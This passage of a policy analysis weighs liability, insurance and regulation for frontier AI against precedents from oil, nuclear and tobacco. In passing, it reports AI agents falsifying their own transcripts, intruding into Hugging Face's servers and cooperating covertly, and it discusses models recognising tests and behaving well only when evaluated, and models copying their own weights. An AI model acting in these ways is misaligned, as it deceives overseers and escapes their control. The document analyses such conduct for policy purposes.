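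Shipowners reacted similarly to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. As Congress prepared to increase their liability for spills, some planned to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that single-ship companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991. Much of that increase may have come before the act. The oil companies Shell and Elf Aquitaine and the shipping company A.P. Moeller also announced that they would ship less oil to the United States in their own tankers.

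Oil wells still move to companies that are less able to clean them up. A study of four states from 1992 to 2023, summarised in NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), found that idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a sale than wells that had not changed hands. Wells bought by small firms were the least likely to be plugged. But small firms sometimes have a legitimate reason to buy an old well, because they can run it more cheaply and keep it producing longer.

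Alberini and Austin tested whether strict liability reduced chemical spills despite these tactics. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of states that applied strict liability to the cleanup of toxic sites rose from 27 to 40. A simple comparison showed no benefit, but states with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. After adjusting for this, Alberini and Austin found that it made spills less serious. The finding depends heavily on that adjustment, so it is weaker evidence than the Texas study.

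An AI developer could use the same tactics by running its most dangerous tests in a subsidiary or licensing a model to a start-up with few assets. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make this harder by letting victims collect full damages from any developer that contributed to a model.

### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can rust and leak into drinking water. Many stations are small businesses that could not afford to clean up a serious leak. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners to hold at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from a private insurer or a state fund.

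Most state funds charged every owner the same small fee, typically about $100 per tank each year, and raised the rest from a fuel tax. The owner of a rusting 30-year-old tank paid the same fee as the owner of a new double-walled tank. Michigan's fund ran out of money in the mid-1990s, and the state closed it. Owners then had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak, so many closed or replaced their worst tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) found that leaks fell by more than 20 per cent compared with neighbouring states that kept their funds. The change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

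Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, also found that insurance reduced leaks. They argued that it can work where fines and safety rules fail. Fines do not deter a station owner who would go bankrupt before paying them in full, and officials cannot inspect every tank, but they can easily check whether each owner has insurance.

This is encouraging for Weil's proposal to make AI developers buy insurance, but AI differs from tanks in two important ways. Insurers can see how old a tank is and what it is made of, whereas nobody knows which features of an AI model best predict a catastrophe. Insurance also has less of an advantage over inspection for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers to inspect.

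### Superfund, the Oil Pollution Act and inadequate bonds

American environmental law often combines strict liability with financial assurance. Superfund liability is strict, and the EPA can either order a polluter to clean up a site or clean it up itself and bill the polluter. If nobody can pay, the money comes from a public fund, which Congress finances partly through taxes on chemicals and petroleum.

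The average cleanup of a high-priority site costs $43 million, but some cost far more. Lyondell, Asarco and Chemtura faced Superfund claims of $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion and $2.1 billion (Akey and Appel). All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of each claim. Superfund also required the EPA to make dangerous industries show in advance that they could pay. The agency took 36 years to propose the first such rule, for hardrock mines, and abandoned it in 2018.

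The Oil Pollution Act makes companies strictly liable for oil spills. Before most large ships can use American ports, their owners must obtain a certificate of financial responsibility, proving they can pay up to the act's liability limit. An offshore oil operator must pay the whole cost of removing the oil, but its liability for other damages is capped. The cap was $75 million in 2010 and has been about $168 million since 2023. It does not apply if the operator was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule.

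Financial assurance fully protects the public only if the required amount is large enough, and for oil wells it rarely is. Capital & Main reported that bonds cover less than 2 per cent of the $151.3 billion that states expect to need if they have to clean up the wells themselves. Public Citizen reported that the average bond on federal land was once $2,122 per well, when even a cheap cleanup cost $35,000. In Texas, bonds covered a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021).

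The Texas bonds still changed how companies behaved, because insurers refused or overcharged the riskiest ones. A bond can therefore reduce accidents even when it is too small to pay for them. Some states are now trying to match bonds more closely to risk. Utah, for example, requires larger bonds from companies with many low-producing wells, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

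### Deepwater Horizon and a company that could pay

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. BP, the well's main owner, had made nearly $17 billion in profit the year before. It waived the $75 million liability cap and set aside $20 billion for claims. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, so the cap would not have applied anyway. By 2018 BP put the total cost at about $65 billion.

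BP survived by selling oil fields and other assets, suspending its dividend and spreading the payments over many years. If the well had belonged to a company with $1 billion, victims and taxpayers would have borne nearly all the loss.

The Deepwater Horizon spill is better evidence that liability can compensate victims than that it can prevent disasters. BP had tens of billions of dollars at stake and still took serious risks with the well. Regulation also failed, since federal officials had approved BP's drilling plans and inspected the rig.

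### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In 1957 a government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could do $7 billion of property damage. Insurers had no record of such accidents and offered only $60 million of cover. Private companies were unwilling to build reactors without more protection. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability at $560 million and promised public money for most of it. Congress later replaced the public money with payments from the industry.

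The act now has two layers of cover, and Congress decides what happens beyond them.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Retrospective payments | The operators of all of about 95 large reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge |
| Losses above the cap | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

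Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm to the public. The plant's insurers would pay the first $500 million. The operators of all 95 reactors, including those who did nothing wrong, would split the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The act limits payments to about $25 million per reactor a year, so they would take four years to pay. If the accident did $100 billion of harm, the two layers would provide about $16 billion. The operator would owe nothing more, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate people for the other $84 billion. The act commits Congress to respond but does not set an amount.

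In a serious accident, operators also give up the right to argue that they took reasonable care. The insurance covers suppliers and contractors as well, so victims do not have to work out which company made the mistake.

The system has never faced a very large claim. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the industry has never had to make retrospective payments.

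The act is much better at compensating victims than at deterring operators. An operator that causes a $100 billion accident pays the same $158 million per reactor as a careful operator that had no accident. It would also lose its own plant, which is a strong reason to take care, but that loss does not depend on how much harm other people suffer. To prevent accidents, the United States relies mainly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects every reactor.

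### Fukushima and the rescue of TEPCO

Japanese law made nuclear operators strictly liable, without a cap, for the harm they caused, but required financial assurance of only ¥120 billion per site, about $1.5 billion in 2011. After an earthquake and tsunami in March of that year, three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, could not pay, so the government set up a new body to finance compensation, and in 2012 it put ¥1 trillion into the company and took control. TEPCO must repay the compensation money over several decades, with help from Japan's other nuclear operators. Japan created a shared industry fund similar to the American one, but only after the accident.

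In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion. About ¥8 trillion of this was for dismantling the plant, which the American Price-Anderson fund would not cover. The other ¥15.4 trillion, roughly $100 billion, was about six times the size of that fund.

Some of TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion. No individual could pay that much, and a higher court overturned the order in 2025. Personal liability may frighten directors, as Ramakrishnan suggests, but it cannot cover the losses from a disaster of this size.

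### Should AI copy the nuclear system?

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argues for applying a version of the nuclear system to AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit and would have to buy insurance, while other companies in the supply chain would be protected from liability. Insurers would then have a reason to study the dangers, monitor developers and press for stricter safety rules. Trout presents this as a complement to regulation.

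A shared fund might also make developers watch each other. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. But the retrospective payment at the time was only $5 million per reactor, so operators were probably more worried that another accident would shut down the whole industry.

Weil wants compulsory insurance without a cap on liability, because a cap would give developers no financial reason to prevent losses above it. Congress accepted this drawback for nuclear power in 1957 because companies would not build reactors without protection, but AI developers are already building frontier models without it. Nuclear operators must also satisfy a powerful licensing agency, and frontier developers have no equivalent. If Congress copied the cap without the licensing, it would weaken developers' incentive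 to be careful without adding regulation to compensate.

The money would also be harder to raise from a few AI developers. If five developers had to provide the same $15 billion as the 95 reactors, each would owe $3 billion. The developer that caused the disaster might be bankrupt, which would leave four to pay. If the disaster led governments to halt frontier AI, those four might be unable to pay too.

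Insurers face a similar problem because many AI failures may happen at once for the same reason. An insurer might cover 10,000 fuel tanks, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $125,000 leak in any year. If the tanks leak independently, the insurer will pay for about 100 leaks a year, costing $12.5 million, and will hardly ever pay for more than 130. If instead the only cause of leaks is a software fault that has a 1 per cent chance each year of making every tank leak at once, the average cost is still $12.5 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $1.25 billion at any time. A flaw in a widely used AI model could have a similar effect, since every customer runs a copy of the same model.

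Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base prices. If the yearly chance of a loss that would use up a $10 billion policy is 0.02 per cent, a fair premium is $2 million. If the chance is 2 per cent, it is $200 million. An insurer that cannot tell which chance is closer to the truth may charge the higher price or refuse to sell the policy.

Lawmakers could still require insurance for the full possible harm, but this could effectively ban useful activity. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell showed that the best requirement can be lower than the full possible harm, because a higher one keeps out some people whose activity is worth more than the risk it creates. Requiring every developer to have $100 billion of insurance would currently stop frontier development, since nobody sells that much. Some campaigners would welcome this,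 but if that is the aim, Congress should debate it openly as a ban.

### What frontier developers could pay

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its November 2 securities filing. It had made an operating profit the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

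Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is in a much stronger position, with a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. The table shows how long each company would take to bring in enough money to cover losses of different sizes. It uses revenue for Anthropic because the company had no operating profit in the quarter.

| Size of loss | Anthropic's revenue, at the third-quarter rate | Alphabet's profit, at the 2024 rate |
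|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 days | 4 days |
| $10 billion | 8 weeks | 5 weeks |
| $100 billion | 18 months | 1 year |
| $1 trillion | 15 years | 10 years |

Alphabet and Anthropic could each probably pay $1 billion, which is far more than the intrusions of 2026 are likely to have cost. Anthropic could probably also pay $10 billion by raising money from investors or through insurance. Alphabet could pay $100 billion over several years, much as BP spread out its payments for Deepwater Horizon. For Anthropic, a bill that large would exceed a year's revenue, and its running costs were already higher than its revenue in the third quarter. Neither company could pay $1 trillion without help.

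Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, so its shareholders had a great deal to lose from a large award of damages. While a company's shares are worth that much, the threat of a $100 billion judgment should influence its decisions. But this value depends on future profits, and a catastrophe could destroy them just when the company needed to raise money. BP could sell oil fields that had nothing to do with the spill, but an AI developer's main assets are its models and its staff. After a disaster, governments might ban the models and the staff might leave.

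The spending commitments could also reduce what victims receive. In an American bankruptcy, people with claims for damages usually share what is left with other unsecured creditors, including suppliers whose contracts the company has broken. Suppose a developer has $100 billion left and owes $100 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers. Each creditor would receive 25 cents per dollar owed, so victims would get $25 billion. The real share would depend on the contracts and on how easily suppliers could find other customers.

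Financial assurance could help most with losses between about $1 billion and $10 billion, which smaller frontier developers might not be able to pay but insurers might cover. A shared industry fund could raise that coverage to tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses, governments would have to pay, as Japan did, or leave the victims without full compensation.

Not even a government could pay for the worst disasters. If a pandemic designed with an AI model killed 100 million people, the loss would be $1,000 trillion at the $10 million per life that American agencies use, which is more than eight times the world's annual output. A loss a thousand times smaller would already bankrupt a developer, so liability for the full amount would add no further deterrent.

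## Courts and agencies as judges of technical risk

Whether lawmakers choose liability or regulation, somebody has to decide how much safety is enough. Even under strict liability, a jury would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe to set Weil's near-miss damages.

A court would examine a case like the Hugging Face intrusion in great detail. Lawyers would question OpenAI's engineers under oath and hire rival experts to explain the records. The court would learn much less about how other developers run their tests. An agency could compare them all and act before an attack, but it would depend mostly on what the developers told it.

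The evidence may also be gone by the time a case reaches court. Shavell noted that an accident can destroy the proof of whether a firm took a precaution. AI models can cause the same problem, since some of the OpenAI agents falsified their own transcripts.

### Judges, juries and hindsight

People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. About a quarter said yes. Other volunteers heard the same facts but also learned that the flood had happened, and 57 per cent of them thought the city had been negligent. Warning volunteers about this bias made no significant difference.

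Juries can punish a company for studying a risk. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 mock jurors cases about a car maker that had decided against a safety improvement. The jurors treated the company more harshly if it had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save, which is the kind of comparison economists use to define the ideal level of care. Companies that put a higher value on each life faced larger awards, perhaps because the figure gave jurors a starting point.

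When Viscusi put similar questions to nearly 100 state judges, they made somewhat fewer mistakes than ordinary citizens. But in real cases judges and juries usually agree. Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) asked judges how they would have decided cases that juries had heard. In civil trials they agreed with the jury on liability 78 per cent of the time, and when they disagreed, the jury was about as likely to favour the plaintiff as the defendant.

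If judges and juries are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, 78 per cent agreement means each is right about 87 per cent of the time. But hindsight can mislead both in the same case, so their true accuracy may be lower. The study is a good answer to people who trust judges but not juries, but it is weaker evidence that either can assess a new technology.

### Screening expert witnesses

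Judges also decide which experts the jury may hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to admit scientific testimony only if the expert's method is reliable. A judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether experts in the field accept it. Many state courts apply similar rules.

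Few judges have the training to answer these questions. In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges. Nearly all supported the screening of experts, but only about 5 per cent clearly understood what it means for a theory to be testable, and 4 per cent understood error rates.

AI is a harder problem because the field has few established methods for a judge to check. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A judge who applied *Daubert* strictly might therefore exclude both sides' experts on that question. This would usually hurt the plaintiff more, because the plaintiff must prove the case.

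### What agencies can see

The United States government tests frontier models through a small centre in the Commerce Department. It recently renamed the centre from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Anthropic took in about $10 million in revenue every 80 minutes in the third quarter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 budget was about $940 million, or roughly $10 million for each large reactor, although the commission also regulates other nuclear facilities.

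| | Resources | Access to models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | $10 million a year | Voluntary | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand documents and test models | Can restrict a model in the EU |

Pay makes recruiting harder for all three. The British institute advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 in 2025, which is high for a civil servant, but leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. The EU office must use EU pay scales, and only some of its staff work on the safety of frontier models.

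The American centre has also lost its leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily. The centre has stopped publishing its test results. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters (2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope the move will bring it more money and influence. A House committee had already advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call (2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

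The White House has its own framework for evaluating frontier models but is not releasing it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Publishing it could also have helped juries decide what a careful developer should do.

Voluntary access can still produce useful evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An agency with legal powers could demand such evidence and keep trade secrets confidential, but the public would have to trust the agency's judgement.

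### Judges who review agencies

Technical disputes can still reach court under regulation, because companies can challenge an agency's decisions. For forty years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means.

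The old practice of *Chevron* deference helped agencies win. Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, found that agencies won 77 per cent of disputes in which appeals courts applied it, compared with 56 per cent when courts gave the agency's interpretation only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. The difference may exaggerate the effect, because judges had some choice about which approach to use.

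*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, not scientific findings. If Congress adopted the word "imminent" from Anthropic's draft bill, judges would still give considerable weight to an agency's estimate of a model's risk but would decide for themselves whether that risk was imminent. Congress could avoid much of this problem by putting a numerical risk threshold in the statute or expressly letting the agency choose one.

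### Four ways to require safety

Lawmakers also have to choose how precisely to state a duty. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) explains this partly as a choice about when to work out the details. An agency that writes a precise rule does the research in advance. Under a general standard such as reasonable care, developers have to guess what the law requires, and courts decide after an accident.

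Suppose the research for a rule costs $20 million, and without the rule each developer spends $5 million a year on lawyers and consultants to work out its duties. With ten developers, the rule pays for itself in about five months. With two, it takes two years, and the rule may be out of date by then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

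Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, identified 38 methods of attack, including bribing employees and exploiting unknown software flaws. A model might also try to copy its own weights, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses weight security as a safeguard against misaligned models.

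| Type of duty | Possible wording | When somebody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | No more than 1 gigabyte an hour may leave the servers that hold the weights | During inspections |
| Performance standard | The chance of theft must be below 1 per cent a year | During security tests, or after a theft |
| Management-based rule | The developer must write and follow a security plan | When inspectors review the plan |
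| Reasonable care | The developer must do what a careful developer would do | After someone is hurt and sues |

The prescriptive rule, which limits outbound data to 1 gigabyte an hour, is easy to check. At that rate, a thief would need 83 days to send out a 2-terabyte model, which gives the security team time to notice. But compressing the file to a quarter of its size would reduce this to 21 days, and an employee could avoid the limit by carrying the model out on a disk. The rule could also block legitimate work, since a developer that sends customers 100 million answers a day, at 2 kilobytes each, sends out more than 8 gigabytes an hour.

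The performance standard covers every method of theft, but nobody can measure the chance of theft accurately. If each of ten developers had a 2 per cent chance of theft a year, twice the legal limit, there would still be a 36 per cent chance of no thefts in five years. Security experts can try to break in, but they may not try the method a foreign intelligence agency would use. If the regulator waits for an actual theft, it can fine the developer but cannot get the stolen copies back.

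Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argued that requiring companies to make their own plans works best when companies differ and regulators cannot easily measure results. Food safety law, for example, requires many processors to identify where contamination could occur and monitor those points. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, provided some evidence that this approach works, finding that state laws requiring factories to plan how to prevent pollution reduced toxic releases by about 30 per cent.

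California's and New York's AI laws require frontier developers to write their own safety plans and follow them. But a developer could write an inadequate plan that protects only against ordinary criminals, because stopping foreign spies costs much more, and then follow it perfectly. An agency with the power to reject the plan could prevent this, but it would need its own view of how much security is enough.

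Under a duty of reasonable care, a court could consider all 38 methods of attack and any new ones. It could also find that the whole industry had been careless, as a federal appeals court did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios. But the victim of a cyberattack would first have to show that the attacker used the stolen model. The developer could then argue that no reasonable company could have kept out a hostile government. Before the theft, the duty would give the developer little guidance on which precautions to take.

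An agency needs to know less when its minimum rule is combined with liability, because De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci showed that the minimum can fall anywhere within a range. In the earlier example, a rule requiring $20 million of monitoring led a developer with $20 billion to take the full $50 million precaution. If each dollar reduces the risk by the same amount, any minimum between about $17 million and $50 million has the same effect.

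The fines can also be smaller. Without any rule, ignoring the precaution saves the developer $50 million but exposes it to $40 million in expected damages, for a net gain of $10 million. An expected fine of just over $10 million is therefore enough to make it comply, whereas regulation alone would need a fine of just over $50 million. These figures assume that a careful developer owes nothing, so they would change if courts made mistakes.

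### Testing a model that recognises tests

A performance standard works well for car safety because a crash test gives similar results whoever runs it. Emissions tests proved less reliable. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect a test and reduce pollution only while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

AI models can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human group. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

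Suppose a regulator requires that a model take a dangerous action in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. If the model passes all of 30,000 realistic tests, the regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that it meets the standard. But suppose the model recognises 99 per cent of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 tests provide useful evidence, and the regulator may not know which ones. Those 300 show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 100.

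Testing can also fail when developers use the results in training. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether a model has become safer or has only learned to do well on the tests. Regulators could keep some tests secret and monitor models in real use, much as outside researchers tested Volkswagens on the road. This would help less with a rare catastrophe, since the first failure might be the disaster the standard was meant to prevent.

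METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much still depends on expert judgement. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The October review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

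In November METR reviewed the same report's section on AI that speeds up research, this time with much greater access to internal information. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Well-informed experts can therefore agree that a model is probably safe and still disagree about whether it meets a written standard.

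Such disagreements are a bigger problem for licensing than for a duty to test and disclose. Courts face the same scientific uncertainty, although after an accident they know at least one thing the model did.

### The shortage of independent experts

Courts can appoint neutral experts. In 1996 a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence. Two years later they reported that they had found no convincing evidence that implants caused the immune diseases at issue. By then Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy.

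Such a panel would be harder to find for frontier AI, since many of the leading experts work for the developers. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of these companies founded and largely staff many of the independent testing groups. METR, for example, employs people who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some outside experts may still own shares in their former employers or have close friends there. Testing groups also need developers' permission to study unreleased models, and an expert who testifies against a developer could lose that access.

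Agencies have much the same problem when they recruit staff or hire evaluators, though the law could give those evaluators a right of access. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their conclusions. This would help identify evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to developers. Courts could also use the published evidence when no suitable expert is willing to testify.

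### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a way for some victims to reach a jury without expert testimony on what the developer did wrong. Normally, a judge can dismiss a negligence claim if the plaintiff has no evidence of carelessness. Under his malfunction doctrine, the model's behaviour would be enough evidence of carelessness to send the claim to a jury. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

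Courts can already infer negligence from some accidents, and many states let a product's obvious malfunction serve as evidence of a defect. The traditional rule for inferring negligence often depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of the object that caused the injury, which fits AI poorly because users and other companies also influence what a model does.

Ramakrishnan suggests two possible tests for a malfunction. The first is whether the model did something harmful that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person had done it. The second is whether it violated a clear safety expectation of its users or other people. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet the definition. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis from a medical chatbot should not count as a malfunction, so the patient would still need other evidence of negligence.

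The doctrine would help Hugging Face show that OpenAI had breached its duty, because a person who broke into Hugging Face's servers as the models did would probably have committed a crime. OpenAI could still argue in its defence that the flaw was unknown, and purely financial losses would still be difficult to recover.

The more that known precautions reduce the rate of incidents, the more reliably a jury can infer carelessness from an incident. Suppose a fifth of developers are careless, all developers run the same number of models, and the careless developers' models do something criminal ten times as often as the others. The careless developers are then responsible for 71 per cent of these incidents, so a jury that infers carelessness will usually be right. If carelessness only doubles the rate, they are responsible for a third, and the jury will usually be wrong.

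Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The containment failures at several organisations in 2026 might mean that the whole industry was careless, or that even careful developers cannot yet control their models reliably. This uncertainty favours letting the jury hear the developer's explanation. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, under which the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful. That version would be riskier, because jurors affected by hindsight might rarely accept the developer's proof.

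Another objection is that plaintiffs who no longer need to prove a specific mistake may stop looking for one. Ramakrishnan replies that they would still have reason to look because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase damages. He also thinks it is unfair to make a victim with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

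The doctrine would not help people hurt by a stolen model that simply followed the thief's instructions. They would still need experts to explain what the developer should have done to protect the weights.

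## Which system brings hidden risks to light

Most evidence about a dangerous product starts inside the company that makes it. Plaintiffs can get this evidence through discovery, while regulators can inspect the company or require it to report. But nobody can obtain a study that the company never did, and fear of lawsuits may discourage it from doing one.

### How discovery works

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which the company usually asks the judge to dismiss. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Since the Supreme Court's decisions in *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), plaintiffs in federal court have had to state enough facts to make their claim plausible, which can be difficult when the company holds most of the facts.

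If the claim survives, discovery of documents and testimony begins, subject to limits on cost. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the family alleged that the company had rushed its safety testing. OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough tests, including on users' mental health, according to Ramakrishnan. Discovery would let the family's lawyers demand the test records and ask engineers about the schedule.

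Diego Zambrano's *Discovery as Regulation* compares discovery in lawsuits to an agency's power to demand documents. Its example is a suit by Disney shareholders over $140 million paid to a departing executive. Disney won, but discovery had produced 9,000 pages of transcripts, as well as business records and private letters. As a result, Disney's board and several competitors reformed their corporate governance. Zambrano therefore thinks judges should compare the cost of discovery with the cost of an agency investigation, not just with the money at stake.

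Zambrano's argument concerns statutes that Congress expects private plaintiffs to enforce. Most claims against AI developers rest on state tort law, so the argument applies to them only by analogy. It would fit better if Congress passed the AI LEAD Act, which would let victims sue developers in federal court.

### How evidence stays secret

Discovery gives documents to the plaintiff's lawyers, and the public normally sees them only if someone files them in court or shows them at trial. A judge can issue a protective order that forbids the lawyers from sharing them, often to protect trade secrets, and can seal documents in the court's files. Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest groups of federal product-defect cases from the previous 20 years.

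Attorney-client privilege also lets companies withhold private communications with their lawyers about legal advice. The privilege protects honest legal advice, but a company can abuse it by running safety research through its lawyers.

A settlement ends discovery, and the company may pay extra to keep the evidence secret. Suppose a victim's claim is worth $5 million, but a public trial would reveal documents that lead to 200 more claims costing $2 million each. Losing at trial would cost the company $405 million. Both sides would gain if the company paid the victim $20 million to settle in secret, but the other 200 people might never learn that they had a claim.

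In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, the chatbot company in the Garcia case, agreed to settle that case and several similar ones. The agreement came less than eight months after the judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward, and no jury heard the evidence.

### The tobacco documents

From 1954, American cigarette companies told the public that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer. Their own scientists had largely accepted the link by the early 1960s. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was in "the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Three decades later, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

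Smokers had been suing cigarette companies since the 1950s, but the companies made each case extremely expensive. Lawyers for Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, obtained internal company files in a suit filed in 1983 and showed some to a jury. Her family dropped the case in 1992.

The first large set of secret documents to become public came from a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, had copied about 4,000 pages. Someone anonymously sent them to Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, in 1994, and the university put them online the next year.

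Discovery then exposed far more documents. Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry in 1994, and the companies eventually handed over about 35 million pages. They tried to withhold many others as privileged. Privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud, and the judge used this exception to order the release of about 39,000 documents. The case settled in May 1998, just before the jury began deliberating. Minnesota insisted that the companies open their document warehouses to the public, which a private plaintiff seeking money would have had little reason to demand. A national settlement later that year required the companies to put documents online, and the university's archive now holds more than 14 million.

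Investigators at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discovered for themselves that Brown & Williamson had developed a high-nicotine tobacco plant. In 1996 the agency cited this and the companies' internal documents to argue that cigarettes were drug-delivery devices and so fell under its authority. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the FDA that power. The Justice Department also sued the companies, and in 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on the documents in finding that they had deceived the public for decades. Congress cited that ruling when it gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009.

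*Smoke Signals*, a law review article on the tobacco settlement, says that regulators and legislators were unable or unwilling to tackle the industry before the states sued. Even so, regulation arrived 11 years after Minnesota's settlement.

### PFOA and the General Motors ignition switch

In 1999 Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying, sued the chemical company DuPont. His lawyer, Rob Bilott, obtained more than 110,000 pages about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. DuPont had found it in local drinking water by 1984 and had not told residents. Bilott sent the evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency in 2001. DuPont then asked a court to stop him from sharing more, but the court refused.

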